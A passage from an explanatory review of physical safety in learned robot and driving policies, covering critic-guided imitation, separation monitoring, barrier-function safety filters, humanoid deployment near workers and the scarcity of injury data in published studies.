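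where λ sets the weight of the recordings. The critic learns from bootstrapped targets while the policy drives in a simulator. In familiar situations both the critic and the recordings guide the policy, but in unfamiliar ones it relies mainly on the critic.

The reward is simple because the recordings already show normal driving. It is zero until the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road, then falls as the gap narrows. A car that passes 40 cm from another vehicle gets a reward of −0.6 at that moment, so the policy learns from near misses as well as collisions.

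The data covered more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, divided into ten-second scenes. A separate network, trained on human judgments, estimated how likely an existing driving program was to have a collision or near miss in each scene. In the most difficult scenes, the combined method failed at least 38 per cent less often than cloning alone, where failing means hitting another vehicle or leaving the road. Cloning did well in easier scenes that the recordings covered thoroughly.

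The improvement cannot all be attributed to bootstrapping, because the critic also supplied information about collisions that the clone never received, and the policy practised on situations it had produced itself. Practice alone was not enough, since an imitation method that trained in the simulator without a reward also did much worse in hard scenes. The combined method improved by 40 per cent on reinforcement learning without the recordings, which produced a policy that tended to swerve and accelerate abruptly. A critic trained on recorded returns from the same simulated drives might have helped just as much, but Lu and colleagues did not test one.

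The test scenes replayed the recorded movements of other road users, who could not react to the car. If the policy braked where the original driver had not, a vehicle behind could drive into it. In a newer driving study, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a policy trained on ten minutes of human driving had a collision in 32.0 per cent of scenes with replayed traffic but was at fault in only 25.0 per cent.

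The same study qualifies the earlier finding that CAT-K, which trains a policy on its own drives while keeping it close to the recordings, reduces collisions. For policies trained on parts of a large Waymo dataset, CAT-K generally helped them get further along their routes, but they also collided and drove off the road more often. Collisions may have increased simply because a car that gets further has more opportunities to hit something.

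Recent driving systems still combine recorded actions with a critic. *Apollo World*, the traffic model from the section on self-produced situations, has a final stage of reinforcement learning because imitation does not directly penalise collisions. It estimates each action's advantage from a mixture of short and long recorded segments, about 20 steps on average, with the critic's estimate at the end of each. The model also continues to imitate the recordings during this stage. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on imitation alone, since NAVSIM, a widely used set of real driving data, includes examples of bad human driving.

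Training on better recordings sometimes works better than optimising a hand-written safety objective. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) starts with a driving model that sometimes reacts too weakly. In one test it braked for a pedestrian at only about 2.5 metres per second squared and hit them. At that rate, a car travelling at 36 kilometres an hour needs 20 metres to stop. Training the model to copy what human drivers did when they took over from it raised its success rate across five kinds of difficult scenario to 75.3 per cent. The paper's own method of learning from takeovers did best in four of the five. Optimising the model for predefined goals such as collision avoidance did slightly better when the car met oncoming traffic, whose movements are fairly predictable, but brought limited improvement elsewhere.

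### Protection outside the policy

Engineers can also limit what a robot does, however its policy was trained. The simplest limits are on speed and force. The energy of an impact grows with the square of speed, so a 4 kg part of an arm carries 2 joules at 1 metre per second but only 0.125 joules at 0.25 metres per second. Such a limit holds even if the policy commands more, although a sharp tool can still be unsafe to touch.

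*Separation monitoring* slows or stops the robot when a person comes too close. The minimum distance is roughly

person's speed × (reaction time + braking time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards them at 1 metre per second and needs 0.3 seconds and 15 cm to brake. If a dedicated sensor triggers the brakes within 0.1 seconds, the robot needs 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89 metres of separation to stop in time. If it relied on a policy with a reaction time of 0.48 seconds, the longest for π0.5 in the earlier example, it would need almost 1.9 metres. A separate sensor also works when the policy has misinterpreted the scene. An emergency stop is a further safeguard, but someone has to press it in time.

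A *safety filter* permits more movement, because it changes only unsafe commands, and those as little as possible. A filter based on a control barrier function limits how fast the robot may approach a boundary. In a simple version, the permitted speed is a constant times the remaining distance. With a constant of 2 per second, an arm 40 cm from a wall may approach it at up to 0.8 metres per second, so if the policy commands 1 metre per second, the filter reduces it to 0.8. At 10 cm the limit is 0.2, and at the wall it is zero. This works only if the filter has the wall's position and a model of how the arm will respond.

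Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, compared several such methods in simulation. In one task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, they measured how much of the time each controller broke its limits as the amount of training data grew. Two methods, a barrier-function filter and a controller that planned its movements with a model, began with a physical model of the cart whose parameters were far too high, and used data to correct it. Both needed far less data to reduce violations than a reinforcement learning policy with a learned filter and no physical model. After training, all three kept within the limits about equally well. Reinforcement learning without a filter also improved, but never matched the two model-based methods.

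In a second test, a simulated drone had to follow a path that went outside its permitted area. The planner kept the drone inside the area but followed the path less accurately, whereas the policy with the learned filter struggled to balance staying inside with following the path. However, carts and drones have well-understood physics, and engineers cannot model a cluttered kitchen or a child's next action as reliably.

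When no such model is available, a filter can learn from data which states are safe, and its estimates may then be bootstrapped. FISOR, from the benchmark section, uses a critic of this kind while the robot runs to choose the action with the lowest estimated danger from 16 candidates. Because it ranks actions by these estimates, an error can make a riskier action look safest. A filter that only classifies states as safe or unsafe tolerates moderate errors better, except near the boundary, where accuracy matters most and a small error can change the classification. A policy that gains reward by working close to the limit will also tend to reach states that the filter wrongly treats as safe. Adding a learned filter to a cloned policy can therefore reintroduce the kind of error that cloning avoids.

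### Humanoids leave their enclosures

*What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) cites a projection that annual shipments of humanoid robots will grow from about 2,500 in 2024 to around 82,000 in 2026. Most of the industry has so far kept these robots apart from workers. *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Agility Robotics required physical barriers around its earlier Digit robots, but designed the Digit 5, announced in September 2026, to work near people without them.

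The Digit 5 uses new sensors and AI software to detect people nearby. A separate software safety control can then make the robot stop or sit down to avoid a collision. The robot also signals with lights and sounds when it is about to move. The collision protection depends on how reliably the software recognises a person, but it may not depend on how the robot learned its tasks.

An arm bolted to the floor can usually lock its joints when the power goes off, but a standing humanoid may fall, and some carry heavy loads (about 50 pounds, or 23 kg, for the Digit 5). A humanoid needs working balance control to sit down safely. If that control is learned, as in LeVERB, the emergency response also depends on a trained policy. Claims Journal notes that humanoids with legs are less predictable than similar robots on wheels and pose a greater risk to people nearby.

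Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working outside enclosures within 18 months, although the safety standards for this are far from ready. He also reports the view of Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that sells data services to AI developers, that humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving car companies in building systems to learn from failures and unexpected events. iMerit would benefit if humanoid makers invested in such systems, but the concern is reasonable because injuries are more likely in rare and confusing conditions than in the good conditions of a polished demonstration.

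Agility says its robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. Even if they had injured nobody in that time, the true rate could be as high as one injury in about 22,000 hours (roughly 11 years of full-time work), at the 95 per cent confidence level. Earlier Digit models also worked behind barriers, so most of those hours probably provide little evidence about the risk of working next to people.

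### Harm that studies rarely count

Published results seldom include the quantities needed to judge physical safety. The studies of π∗0.6 and RL Token measure success and throughput. The Waymo study counts collisions but does not measure their severity. PAC-ACT, which recorded peak contact force in 50 trials, is an exception. Another is AsyncVLA, a navigation model covered by Kadam and Parsa, which reached its goal among pedestrians without a collision in 85 per cent of trials. This figure does not distinguish collisions from failures to reach the goal.

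High success rates can also depend on the exact test conditions. Kadam and Parsa describe a test in which moving objects slightly from their training positions cut two VLAs' success rates on LIBERO from more than 90 per cent to zero. In another, changing the camera angle or the robot's starting pose reduced success from about 95 per cent to below 30. A collision rate measured in one room could depend just as much on the conditions there. They recommend that future papers report at least the training data, number of robot types, model size and computing time, but they don't include contact force, near misses or injuries in that minimum.

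Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that acts as intended 99 per cent of the time will still make 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements a day. Few of those mistakes may hurt anyone, but a success rate doesn't measure how many do.

Incident records could fill part of this gap if they identified which component selected the dangerous movement and how that component was trained, but they seldom do. Comparing two training methods would also take many hours of operation. Suppose robots trained by one method injure someone once in 10,000 hours, and robots trained by another do so half as often. A study would need about 450,000 hours with each method to distinguish them reliably, which is seven times Digit's total to date. Both groups would also have to do similar work near similar numbers of people.
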